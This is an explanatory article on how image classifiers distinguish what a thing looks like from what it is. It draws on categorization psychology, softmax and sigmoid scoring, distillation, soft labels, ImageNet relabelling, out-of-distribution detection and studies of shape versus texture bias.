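# How image classifiers represent what a thing looks like and what it is

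## Looking like a dog and being a dog

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "dog" or "shoe". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label using arithmetic whose adjustable numbers are set by training on many example pictures. One label is usually enough for an ordinary photograph, but some pictures have two reasonable labels, one for what the thing looks like and one for what it is. A cloud with a snout, two ears and a tail looks like a dog, and a long patterned shoe lying in the grass looks like a snake. Someone might want to know either label, and a classifier that returns only one leaves the other question unanswered.

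Lookalikes, such as the cloud and the shoe, resemble members of a category without belonging to it. Resemblance is the degree to which a thing looks like members of a category, regardless of what it is. Category membership is whether the thing is an instance of the category under a stated labelling rule. This question usually has a yes-or-no answer, but only once someone has settled the rule.

### When people give two answers

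Psychologists were arguing about this difference long before anyone built a good image classifier. Influential theories from the 1970s held that people classify by similarity, calling a creature a bird if it is similar enough to a typical bird. These theories imply that nothing should be more similar to one category but more likely to belong to another.

In 1989 the psychologist Lance Rips reported that people's judgments of what a thing is can differ from their judgments of what it is similar to. *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments* (Thibaut and Dupont, 1997) describes his experiment. Rips read people a description of an object three inches across, halfway between a US quarter (which his subjects put at one inch) and the smallest pizza (five inches). He asked some people which of the two the object was, and 63% chose the category whose members vary in size, such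 as the pizza. He asked others which it was more similar to, and 69% chose the category of fixed size, such as the quarter.

This makes sense because the law fixes the diameter of a quarter, so a three-inch quarter can't exist, while a three-inch pizza would just be unusual. But the object is more similar in size to quarters, because every quarter differs from it by two inches and only the smallest pizza is that close.

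Smith and Sloman repeated the experiment in 1994 and found a weaker effect: 67% chose the variable category when judging membership, and similarity judgments split evenly. When they added that the object was silver-coloured, the gap between the two judgments disappeared, with 77% putting it in the fixed category and 74% finding it more similar to that category. They concluded that people weigh typical features as well as strict requirements when they classify. *The Differential Effects of Causes on Categorization and Similarity* gives evidence against this. Its experiment used stimuli rich in typical features, the conditions under which Smith and Sloman had found that people relied on similarity alone, and causal knowledge still affected classification much more than it affected similarity judgments.

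Thibaut and Dupont ran their own test with invented shapes, which avoid the strangeness of a silver pizza. Each shape had four legs, grouped either as one and three or as two and two, and this grouping alone determined its category. Each also had a much more eye-catching top, usually of the same kind as others in its category. Twenty-two students learned the two categories and then saw new shapes that combined the legs of one category with the top typical of the other. Of the 11 students who had seen no such mixtures in training, 10 sorted the new shapes by their legs but judged similarity by their tops. Of the 11 who had seen a mixed shape in each category during training, only 2 did so.

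The same people gave both answers about the same shapes, which makes the result more persuasive than a comparison between groups. Rips took classification and similarity to be different processes, but Thibaut and Dupont think there is one process that sometimes works on different features. If they are right, a system could give both answers without two separate mechanisms, as long as it had two ways of weighting what it already registers.

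Hampton, the main sceptic, argues in *Similarity and Categorization* that similarity explains how most everyday concepts work. According to his summary of the pizza experiment, people found the object about equally similar to both categories, so the 69% figure deserves some caution. He also objects that the materials are peculiar (an object with a size and no other properties) and that the questions presuppose a correct answer, when some things may be borderline cases. He then reanalysed older data on everyday categories and found that judgments of similarity and membership often agree but can differ. For sports, how typical people found an item almost perfectly predicted how willing they were to include it in the category. For fish, many items broke this pattern.

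### The raccoon that became a skunk

In experiments also from 1989, Frank Keil showed children a picture of, say, a raccoon, told them that doctors had altered it by surgery, and then showed them the result, which looked like a skunk. Kindergarten children tended to say that the animal was now a skunk, while fourth-graders said that it was still a raccoon. But children of every age accepted that a manufactured object could become something else, as when the story turned a coffeepot into a bird feeder. *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects* (Asplin, 1998) describes Keil's experiments and a stricter replication.

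For her replication, Asplin used an interviewer who followed a script and did not know the hypothesis. She tested fifteen seven-year-olds, fifteen ten-year-olds and fifteen adults, and scored each answer from 1 (the thing has changed) to 3 (it is still what it was). The effect was much smaller than in the original study. On familiar animals and plants, the first answers of the seven-year-olds averaged 1.0 and those of the adults only 1.6, so many adults said the altered raccoon was a skunk. Scores were higher when the interviewer asked what kind of babies the animal would have, with adults averaging 2.27 and seven-year-olds 1.48.

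In one interview in Asplin's thesis, an adult heard a story in which doctors made a tarsier, a small tree-dwelling animal, look like a koala. The adult first called it a koala. When the interviewer asked why, the adult said it looked like a koala but was probably still the original animal. "What is it?" is a poor way to ask about category membership because people often hear it as a question about looks. They say what kind of animal they think it is only when asked a question that looks cannot settle.

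Appearance can influence people even when they are judging what a thing is. Hampton asked people about an animal that had two zebra parents but, after a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third agreed that it was really a zebra.

### Membership needs a rule

Whether a toy dog counts as a dog depends on the labelling rule. A zoologist would exclude it because it isn't an animal born to dogs. A toyshop indexing its photographs might label it "dog" so that customers who search for that word can find it. Neither is mistaken about the toy, so a claim that a classifier got it wrong means little unless we know which rule applies.

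In *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, Mueller (2020) compares human and machine classification and points out that people base categories on similarity, explicit rules or theories. Dog breeds that look very different belong to the same category because of their biology. Whether an animal is a pet depends on where it lives, not on its shape.

People can judge some members of a category to be better examples than others even when a strict rule decides what belongs. Asplin describes a 1983 study in which Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman asked people to rate how well various numbers served as examples of an odd number, from 1 (very good) to 7 (very poor). The number 3 got 1.6 and 447 got 3.7, yet everyone agreed that it makes no sense to ask to what degree 447 is odd. For fruit, 57% thought that the question of degree did make sense.

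On a more radical view, the question of whether an object belongs to a category can be empty. In *Neural Categories*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a factory that sorts objects into "bleggs" and "rubes". A typical blegg is blue, egg-shaped and furred, glows in the dark and contains vanadium. A typical rube is red, cube-shaped and smooth, does not glow and contains palladium. Yudkowsky describes two networks that could predict an object's hidden properties from its visible ones. The first links each of the five properties directly to every other, which takes ten connections. The second links each property to a single central unit for "blegg or rube", which takes five. The second network is faster and needs fewer new connections when a property is added, and Yudkowsky guesses that brains are closer to it.

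Yudkowsky argues that the central unit can make a question seem open after every observable fact is known. Once you have checked an object's colour, shape, texture, glow and contents, there is nothing left to find out in the first network, but in the second the central unit's value can still be unsettled. A mind built that way would still wonder whether the object was *really* a blegg. Yudkowsky thinks this is why people went on arguing about whether Pluto is a planet when astronomers already knew its orbit, shape and mass.

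In a comment under *Neural Categories*, a reader replies that properties usually cluster for a reason. Different physical processes probably produce bleggs and rubes, so "is it really a blegg?" can mean "which process produced this object?" That is a factual question, close to the one Keil's older children were answering about the raccoon.

The two views are more compatible than they seem. Origin is a property, so a person who knew everything about the object would also know its origin, and Yudkowsky's point would stand. But someone looking at a photograph knows much less, because it shows one side of a thing at one moment and omits its weight, insides and parents. Asking "Is it really a dog?" is then a way of asking for predictions about what the picture leaves out, such as whether the thing would bark or could have puppies, all of which would be false of the cloud.

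### From pixels to a label

The classifier receives a digital picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. A typical input of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. The network processes this list in a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear step, often replacing negative values with zero. In a trained network, units in early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and units in later layers to larger patterns such as fur, wheels or faces.

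The last of these layers yields the embedding, the list of numbers by which the network represents the whole image. In ResNet-50, a widely used design, it has 2,048 entries. An output head, a final layer that reads the embedding and answers one question about the image, then computes a raw score, or logit, for every label. If h is the embedding, the logit for label k is

z_k = w_k · h + b_k

where w_k is a list of weights for that label, b_k is a constant, and the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. Take a toy embedding of two numbers, (2, 1), and constants of zero. If the weights for "dog" are (1.5, 0.5) and those for "cloud" are (0.5, 2), then "dog" scores 3.5 and "cloud" scores 3, and the program prints "dog". A function named softmax usually turns the logits into positive shares that add up to one.

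The weights come from training on labelled images. The training procedure shows the network a picture, compares the output with the label a person attached, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that label more probable. It repeats this millions of times. The builders choose the list of labels. Mueller notes that one standard list of 1,000, from the ImageNet collection, has more than 100 types of dog but no general "dog" label.

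This procedure gives the network no information about whether a label describes how a thing looks or what kind of thing it is. In ordinary photographs, things that look like dogs are dogs, so a network that learned only how dogs look would do about as well in training as one that learned which things are dogs. Mueller suspects that any match between machine and human categories comes as much from the training sets people design as from the networks. He also observes that real-world size can rarely be recovered from a picture, and that most classifiers could make little or no use of it. That alone would make Rips's three-inch disc hard for such a program.

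CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, does without a fixed list of labels. It is a vision-language model, meaning that it learned from images together with text, and it consists of two networks. One turns an image into an embedding and the other turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same length. To compare them, CLIP uses cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

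cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the image embedding is (3, 4) and the embedding for "a photo of a dog" is (4, 3), their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In each batch, training raised the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each image and its own text, and lowered it between that image and the other texts. To classify an image with CLIP, one writes a caption for each candidate label and picks the caption whose embedding is most similar to the image's. The captions are free text, so one of them can be "a cloud that looks like a dog". One would have to measure whether CLIP places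 a picture of such a cloud nearer to that caption than to "a dog".

### Reading what is inside a network

A network's output label may reveal little about what its embedding contains. Researchers have two common ways to examine the embedding itself.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations while the network stays frozen. Suppose that a layer held just two numbers per image, and that a real dog gave (1, 1), a dog-shaped cloud (1, 0) and an ordinary cloud (0, 0). A probe for "looks like a dog" could read the first number and a probe for "is a dog" the second, and both would succeed even if the network's output head ignored one of the numbers. The main weakness of the method is that a successful probe shows only that someone can extract the information from the layer, not that the network uses it.

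The other is representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems, or a system and a hypothesis, by checking whether the same images are alike in both. It needs no training. For the same three images, a network that represents appearance should place the dog and the dog-shaped cloud close together and the ordinary cloud far from both. A network that represents category membership should place the two clouds close together and the dog far away. The table shows these hypotheses as distances, with 0 for alike and 1 for different, beside some invented measurements from a network.

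| Pair of images | Appearance hypothesis | Category hypothesis | Network (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and dog-shaped cloud | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Dog and ordinary cloud | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Dog-shaped cloud and ordinary cloud | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

Correlating the network's column with each hypothesis gives about 0.94 for appearance and −0.19 for category, so this imaginary network groups the images by looks. Three pairs are far too few to trust, and real studies use many more images. A set of 100 images gives 4,950 pairs.

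The choice of images matters even more than their number. If the dog-shaped cloud is replaced with a second ordinary cloud, both hypotheses predict that the two clouds will be close together and the dog far from each, so no measurement on those pictures can favour one hypothesis over the other. Similarly, if a probe's training pictures contain only real dogs and ordinary clouds, "looks like a dog" and "is a dog" are the same task. Both methods need pictures of lookalikes to distinguish looking like a dog from being one.

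## How one list of labels mixes resemblance with probability

Most classifiers pass their logits through the softmax function, and people usually read the resulting shares as probabilities. For label k with logit z_k, the share is

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where exp(z) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power z, and the sum runs over every label on the list. Suppose that a network with four labels receives a clear photograph of the dog-shaped cloud and computes logits of 5 for "cloud", 4 for "dog" and 0 for both "shoe" and "snake". The exponentials are 148.4, 54.6, 1 and 1, which add up to 205, so the shares are about 0.72, 0.27, 0.005 and 0.005.

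Suppose the network then receives a blurred photograph of something white on a hillside, which could be a low cloud or a white dog. If 72 of every 100 such photographs show a cloud and 27 show a dog, a good classifier should again give 0.72 to "cloud" and 0.27 to "dog". But the 0.27 means something different in each case. The first photograph clearly shows a cloud, and "dog" gets its share because of the snout and ears. In the second, 0.27 is the chance that the thing is a dog. A sharper photograph of the hillside would move that share towards 0 or 1, while a sharper photograph of the dog-shaped cloud would only show the snout more clearly.

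### What training rewards

Training favours the second meaning. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ_k t_k log p_k

Here t_k is 1 for the label that a person gave the picture and 0 for every other label, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct label's share. For the dog-shaped cloud, labelled "cloud", the loss is about 0.32. Its slope with respect to each logit is p_k − t_k, which is −0.28 for "cloud" and 0.27 for "dog". Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its slope, so it raises the "cloud" logit and lowers the "dog" logit by almost the same amount, even though the cloud looks like a dog.

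The average loss over many pictures is lowest when each label's share equals the fraction of such pictures that carry the label. A network that reached this minimum after training on many clear dog-shaped clouds would give "dog" a share near zero, so its output would barely show the resemblance. If a real network gives "dog" a noticeable share, this is probably because its training set had few such clouds and it is applying what it learned from ordinary dogs.

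### Scoring each label separately

One alternative is to score each label independently with the sigmoid function:

s_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k))

Sigmoid scores don't have to add up to one. With the same logits, "cloud" gets 0.99 and "dog" gets 0.98, which suits the picture better. Sigmoid scores also depend on the overall level of the logits, whereas softmax shares don't change when the same number is added to every logit. The table compares the original logits with a second set, each lower by 4.

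| Label | First logits | Second logits | Softmax share (either set) | Sigmoid, first | Sigmoid, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 5 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Dog | 4 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Shoe | 0 | −4 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Snake | 0 | −4 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

(The scores of 0.50 for "shoe" and "snake" look odd because the first logits were chosen for the softmax example. A network trained with sigmoids would learn negative logits for labels that don't apply.)

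Still, a reader cannot tell from scores of 0.99 and 0.98 which of the two the thing is, because a photograph of a real dog under a real cloud could get the same scores.

Independent scores don't help much with lookalikes if each training picture still has only one label. The loss for each label is now −log s_k if the label is attached and −log(1 − s_k) if it is not. For a cloud labelled only "cloud", the score of 0.98 for "dog" adds about 4.0 to the loss, so the network learns to lower that score. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) trained networks with this loss because many ImageNet photographs contain several objects. After 270 passes through the training set, ResNet-50 reached 77.8% accuracy on the original labels, against 76.9% with softmax. This gain is useful but isn't evidence that the second-highest score measures resemblance. The paper also reports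 that the second and third guesses of ordinary networks were acceptable much less often than the first, though far more often than chance.

### What the small scores contain

The probabilities a classifier gives to wrong labels carry information about resemblance, even when they are tiny. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a picture of a BMW, which a network is very unlikely to mistake for a garbage truck, but many times less likely to mistake for a carrot. With handwritten digits, one "2" may get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while another "2" gets the reverse. Because the network gives almost all the probability to 2 in both cases, the ratio between the two small numbers is better understood as a record of which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. *Bayesian Dark Knowledge*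 (2015) credits Hinton and colleagues with naming this hidden information "dark knowledge".

They used it to train small networks to imitate large ones, which they call distillation. Because probabilities as small as one in a million barely affect the loss, they first divided every logit by a "temperature" T before applying softmax. In the cloud example, T = 5 turns the shares into about 0.39, 0.32, 0.14 and 0.14, so the gap between "dog" and "shoe" noticeably influences the small network.

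"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test on handwritten digits in which a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. In another test, every 3 was removed from the pictures used for distillation, so the small network could learn about 3s only from the probability that the large one gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. It got 133 of the 1,010 test images of 3s wrong, mostly because its bias for that label, a constant added to the label's score, was much too low. Raising the bias by 3.5, a value chosen for the best results on the test set, reduced those errors to 14.

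This is strong evidence that wrong-label scores can teach a network what a category looks like. It is weaker evidence that the scores match human judgments of resemblance, because which images a network treats as similar depends on the cues it uses, such as texture or shape.

Label smoothing, a common training method, does not use this information. It replaces the target of 1 for the correct label with a value such as 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other labels. This discourages extreme confidence, but a network that matched the targets perfectly would give "dog" and "shoe" the same probability for the dog-shaped cloud.

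Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, compared network scores with human judgments. They collected 16 new pictures for each of eight categories, including bananas, bathtubs and teapots, and asked 30 people how well each picture fitted their idea of the category. They then correlated the ranking from these ratings with the ranking from the scores that each of three networks gave to the correct label, where 1 would mean identical order. The average correlations for the three networks were 0.67, 0.67 and 0.63. An older method that counts simple local image features reached 0.28, while the ratings from two random halves of the human group correlated at 0.92.

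The correlation varied widely between categories. When the three networks' predictions were averaged, it was 0.85 for coffee mugs but only 0.28 for teapots. People preferred yellow bananas without spots, while one network rated a spotted banana and a greenish plantain about as highly. The same network rated decorative pillows above bed pillows, perhaps because ImageNet has few pictures of bed pillows.

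Lake and colleagues thought softmax shares might behave differently from raw logits, because a category's share falls when the object also resembles something else. But the two predicted the ratings about equally well. The researchers note that the comparison is imperfect, because training to tell categories apart may already have built such contrasts into the logits.

The bigger limitation for lookalikes is that the pictures showed only members of their categories. The results suggest that a network's score for "teapot" partly reflects how typical a teapot is, but we can't infer from them what score a teapot-shaped cloud would get. As the ratings of odd numbers showed, measuring how typical members are doesn't necessarily reveal where the category ends.

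### Labels made from disagreement

Replacing a single label with the full range of answers people give might capture the resemblance that the single label leaves out. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) did this for the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. They asked people to click one of the ten labels as quickly and accurately as they could, and gathered 511,400 judgments, about 51 per picture. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, gives each picture a "soft label", the fraction of people who chose each category. These fractions replace the ones and zeros of t_k in the cross-entropy formula.

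Networks trained on the soft labels were somewhat more accurate than networks trained on the same pictures with single labels. Averaged over eight designs, accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 pictures and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a harder set that included zebras that counted as horses. The networks trained on soft labels were also much less confident when wrong, but only slightly less confident when right.

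The soft labels mostly record doubt. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its pictures are only 32 pixels wide, which makes people disagree. They note that when pictures are sharp and categories don't overlap, people make so few errors that it is hard to learn anything from them. Resemblance influences which mistakes people make, since a blurry cat is easier to take for a dog than for a truck. But a picture can still resemble something else when nobody doubts what it shows. If 51 people looked at a sharp photograph of the dog-shaped cloud and all clicked "cloud", its soft label for "dog" would be zero.

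If 37 of them had instead clicked "cloud" and 14 had clicked "dog", the shares would be 0.73 and 0.27, almost the same as in the softmax example and just as hard to interpret. Everybody may have been unsure, or everybody may have known that it was a cloud, with 14 people thinking the question was about looks, like the adult who first called the altered tarsier a koala. To measure resemblance, one would have to ask people separately what the thing looks like and what it is.

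### What counts as a dog in ImageNet

Each dataset also has its own rule about which lookalikes belong to a category. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) report in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that the instructions for the original ImageNet specified "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." This rule could not hold for every category, because one category is triceratops and there are no photographs of a living one. Hendrycks and colleagues then made ImageNet-R, a test set with the opposite rule, in which a drawn or toy dog counts as a dog. It contains 30,000 paintings, toys, sculptures, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of things in 200 ImageNet categories.

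ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary pictures in those 200 categories and 63.9% of the renditions. The best training method tested, which combined two ways of distorting the training pictures, reduced the second figure to 53.2%. People often use such numbers to measure how badly networks fail outside ordinary photographs. This is fair under ImageNet-R's rule, which in effect treats resemblance to a category as membership in it, but a zoologist would say a network is right not to label a plush dog a dog. The error rate also doesn't distinguish a network that failed to detect the likeness from one that detected it but gave a higher score to a label for the material or the type of toy.

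Beyer and colleagues kept the original pictures but allowed more than one correct answer. They showed people a picture with up to eight candidate labels and asked whether what each label named was present. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures, and a network's top guess counts as correct if it matches any of the picture's labels. In a follow-up study of the remaining errors, people could give "depiction of A as B" as a reason, but nobody did.

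Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set, which is used for testing. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the pictures needed several labels and 3.8% showed nothing from the 1,000 categories. Many of the extra labels are for other objects in the scene, such as the desk under a computer mouse. Others describe the same object in a second way, so a woollen cucumber is now labelled both "cucumber" and "wool". Either answer counts as correct, so the score doesn't show whether a network has recognised both.

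Their annotators kept having to decide whether a toy gun was a toy or a gun. The team kept the category label and added a flag for toys, drawings and other renditions. The flag covers artificial or stylised representations, so a dog-shaped cushion would count as a dog but a dog-shaped cloud presumably would not, even if the cloud looked more like one. EfficientNetV2, a classifier trained on labelled pictures, scored 88.8% on all single-label pictures and 79.0% on the 410 that had only this flag. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a chatbot that accepts images, fell less, from 77.9% to 75.6%.

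### Rejecting what is not on the list

Sometimes no label on the list is right. If the network in the example had no "cloud" label, the remaining logits would give "dog" a share of 54.6/56.6, or 0.96, although the picture would look no more like a dog than before. To catch such cases, developers add an out-of-distribution score, which is meant to separate pictures of the listed categories from everything else. The program rejects a picture if its score falls below a threshold. The simplest score is the largest softmax share, and at 0.96 the program would probably accept the cloud as a dog.

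When a score does reject the cloud, the program can report "none of these". This is correct about category membership, but a dog-shaped cloud, a snake-like shoe and a patch of gravel would all get the same answer. The obvious fix is to print the nearest label next to the rejection. Computing a score based on Mahalanobis distance already involves finding that label. The calculation measures how far a picture's embedding is from the average embedding of each category, allowing for how much embeddings normally vary in each direction, and keeps only the smallest distance.

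But the program then has to use the same distance for both answers. The more a cloud looks like a dog to the network, the closer its embedding will be to those of dogs, and the less likely the program is to reject it. The method should therefore work worst on close lookalikes.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the problem is general. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested whether Mahalanobis distance could pick out pictures of dogs. Given one picture from a known category and one of a dog, the distance ranked them correctly 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and the embeddings of the two overlapped heavily. Scores based on softmax have a different fault. They treat doubt about which label applies as doubt about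 whether any label does. They may reject the blurred picture that could be a cloud or a dog, even though one of the labels is correct, and accept a lookalike for which one label gets a high share of the total.

A better score might not be enough to separate known pictures from outside ones. Li and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on ImageNet networks' embeddings of both groups, including the outside examples that a normal detector never has. Even these classifiers could not fully separate the two groups in the more difficult collections, so a linear classifier could not read at least some of the distinction from the embeddings.

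Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested how often classifiers fail to reject pictures that people had already mislabelled. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, they collected 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that carried one of its labels but belonged to none of its categories. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". They paired eight classifiers with 21 out-of-distribution scores and set each threshold to accept 95% of the ordinary pictures. The best pairing still accepted 64.4% of the 655. Vision-language models did worse with scores computed from their logits, accepting at least 87.0%. Every combination in the study accepted at least 51%.

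These pictures are hard by design, since human checkers had already accepted a wrong label for each one. More than half show close relatives of a listed category, such as a different breed, so the rates for mugs and clouds could be quite different.

However, a similarity score can also fail on pictures that weren't chosen for their resemblance. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) describes a test with CLIP embeddings that scored each picture by its cosine similarity to the most similar of 25,000 ImageNet photographs. The threshold that kept 95% of other ImageNet photographs also kept between 93.7% and 99.3% of the pictures from four outside collections, which researchers normally use as examples of pictures that are far from anything in ImageNet.

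## Which visual cues decide the label

A network with both "cloud" and "dog" among its labels will probably call the dog-shaped cloud a cloud, because only some of the cues point to a dog. The cloud has a dog's outline and parts (a snout, two ears and a tail), and the parts are arranged as they are on a dog. But its texture, the fine pattern that repeats across a surface, is that of a cloud, and its surroundings are sky. The label depends on how heavily the network weighs each cue.

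Ordinary photographs reveal little about how much each cue influences a classifier's label, because every cue in a normal picture of a dog supports the label "dog". Some researchers have therefore made pictures in which the cues conflict, while others have removed one cue at a time. The two methods have led to different conclusions about which cues networks rely on.

### A cat with elephant skin

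The best-known experiment, reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), set shape against texture. The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the textures of another while keeping the first picture's contours. For example, it can combine a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin to produce a cat with grey, wrinkled skin. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 16 everyday categories, five for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category. Both cues came from the same category in 80 images, so only 1,200 had a real conflict.

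People saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of the 16 categories. The researchers did not mention shape or texture, and told them that there was no right answer. Shape bias is the share of shape-based answers among all the answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network labels 240 of the 1,200 images by shape, 560 by texture and 400 as something else. The 400 answers that match neither cue don't count, so its shape bias is 240/800, or 30%.

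People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks in the main comparison scored far lower: 17.2% for VGG-16, 22.1% for ResNet-50, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. All four are ImageNet-trained convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across the picture. The researchers built the images only from objects and textures that all four networks recognised separately, so unfamiliarity with the objects doesn't explain the low scores.

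For the grey cat, ResNet-50 gave 63.9% to "Indian elephant", 26.4% to "indri" (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% to "black swan". That left at most about 0.1% for all the cat labels together. For the original photograph, the network had given 71.1% to "tabby cat".

This picture shows neither a cat nor an elephant. Its contours look like a cat's and its surface looks like an elephant's, so shape bias measures which kind of resemblance decides the label, not whether a network's labels depend more on resemblance than on category membership. Texture gives the correct category for the dog-shaped cloud, while shape would give it for a shoe with a snakeskin print.

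### Training on repainted photographs

To find out where the texture bias came from, Geirhos and colleagues made a new training set, Stylized-ImageNet, by rendering every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur in one of these images keeps its contours, but its fur might be replaced by brushstrokes from a seascape, so a network can no longer learn to recognize lemurs by the texture of their fur.

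Training on these pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network's design had not changed, so the researchers concluded that the texture bias came from the ImageNet photographs. Texture is usually enough to find the label in those photographs, so training on them does little to make the network learn harder cues.

BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that can only use small areas of the picture. The most restricted one uses areas of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the shape of an animal. It still included the correct label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet, it did so for only 10.0% of pictures, compared with 79.0% for the full ResNet-50.

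After training only on repainted pictures, the network's top guess was right for 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 76.1% for the usual version. Training on both collections and then again on the ordinary one brought accuracy to 76.7%.

A network's shape bias can jump from 22% to 81% without the network getting better at recognising shapes. The network that gave 240 shape answers and 560 texture answers has a shape bias of 30%. If it lost most of its ability to recognise textures and gave only 60 texture answers, its shape bias would rise to 80%, although it still recognised the same 240 shapes. For this reason, *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) also reports the share of all images for which the answer matches either cue, which in this example would fall from 67% to 25%.

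### Pieces of an outline

"Shape" can mean the whole outline of a dog or just the curve of an ear. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested whether networks use the whole outline or only pieces of it. They mainly tested VGG-19, a CNN trained on ImageNet.

One of their tests used 20 photographs of glass figurines, half of them animals. Neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet gave the expected name as its top guess for any of the 20. VGG-19 labelled a glass goose "web site" and a glass otter "oxygen mask". Its top five guesses for a glass peacock included "water jug", which at least fits the material, since water jugs are often made of glass. For 15 of the 20 figurines, VGG-19 gave the expected name a probability below 0.1%, which is what each label would get if the network divided its probability equally among all 1,000. The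 network may have registered what these 15 figurines resembled, but its output didn't show it.

The networks did better on plain black silhouettes. VGG-19 had the right label in its top five for 20 of 40, so it must have been using something about shape. Baker and colleagues then made two altered versions of six silhouettes that the network had recognised. In one, they cut up the object and rearranged its parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local curves and edges. In the other, they kept the overall shape but gave it a saw-toothed edge.

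VGG-19's top five labels included the right one for five of the six rearranged objects, but for none of the six jagged ones. People who had one second to look recognised 23% of the rearranged objects and 92% of the jagged ones.

Six silhouettes is a small sample and VGG-19 is an old network, but the difference is large. It may explain why a dog-shaped cloud would not look much like a dog to such a network. The cloud's large-scale outline roughly matches a dog's, but its small-scale contour does not, since its edge billows where a dog's would have fur, claws or a nose.

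The importance of shape also varied with the type of object. When the researchers filled 40 silhouettes with another object's texture, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, VGG-19 ranked the shape label above the texture label for 14 of 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of 20 animals. They suggest this is because an animal's outline changes with its pose, while many tools and instruments have a distinctive part, such as the claw of a hammer. If so, a classifier might be more likely to label a hammer-shaped cloud "hammer" than a dog-shaped cloud "dog".

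### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion from the cue-conflict images. They argue that style transfer copies more than texture, since a boat repainted with the texture of chairs also contains chair colours and pieces of chair outline. The borrowed texture covers the background as well as the object, so the texture category fills more of the picture than the shape category. People in the original study also answered by clicking icons that showed each category's outline, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

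They also think that checking which cue a network prefers when cues conflict is the wrong test. A network might follow texture in those images only because the texture is more conspicuous, yet classify ordinary photographs well without it. So they took 800 ordinary photographs from the same 16 categories, weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell.

The researchers disrupted overall shape by cutting each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the squares. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the contour of a head. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals. The second ResNet-50 has the same design as the first but was trained for longer, on pictures distorted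 in more varied ways.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when fine texture was removed, but only 28% when small squares of the image were rearranged. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mostly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. CLIP's results were closest to people's on every measure.

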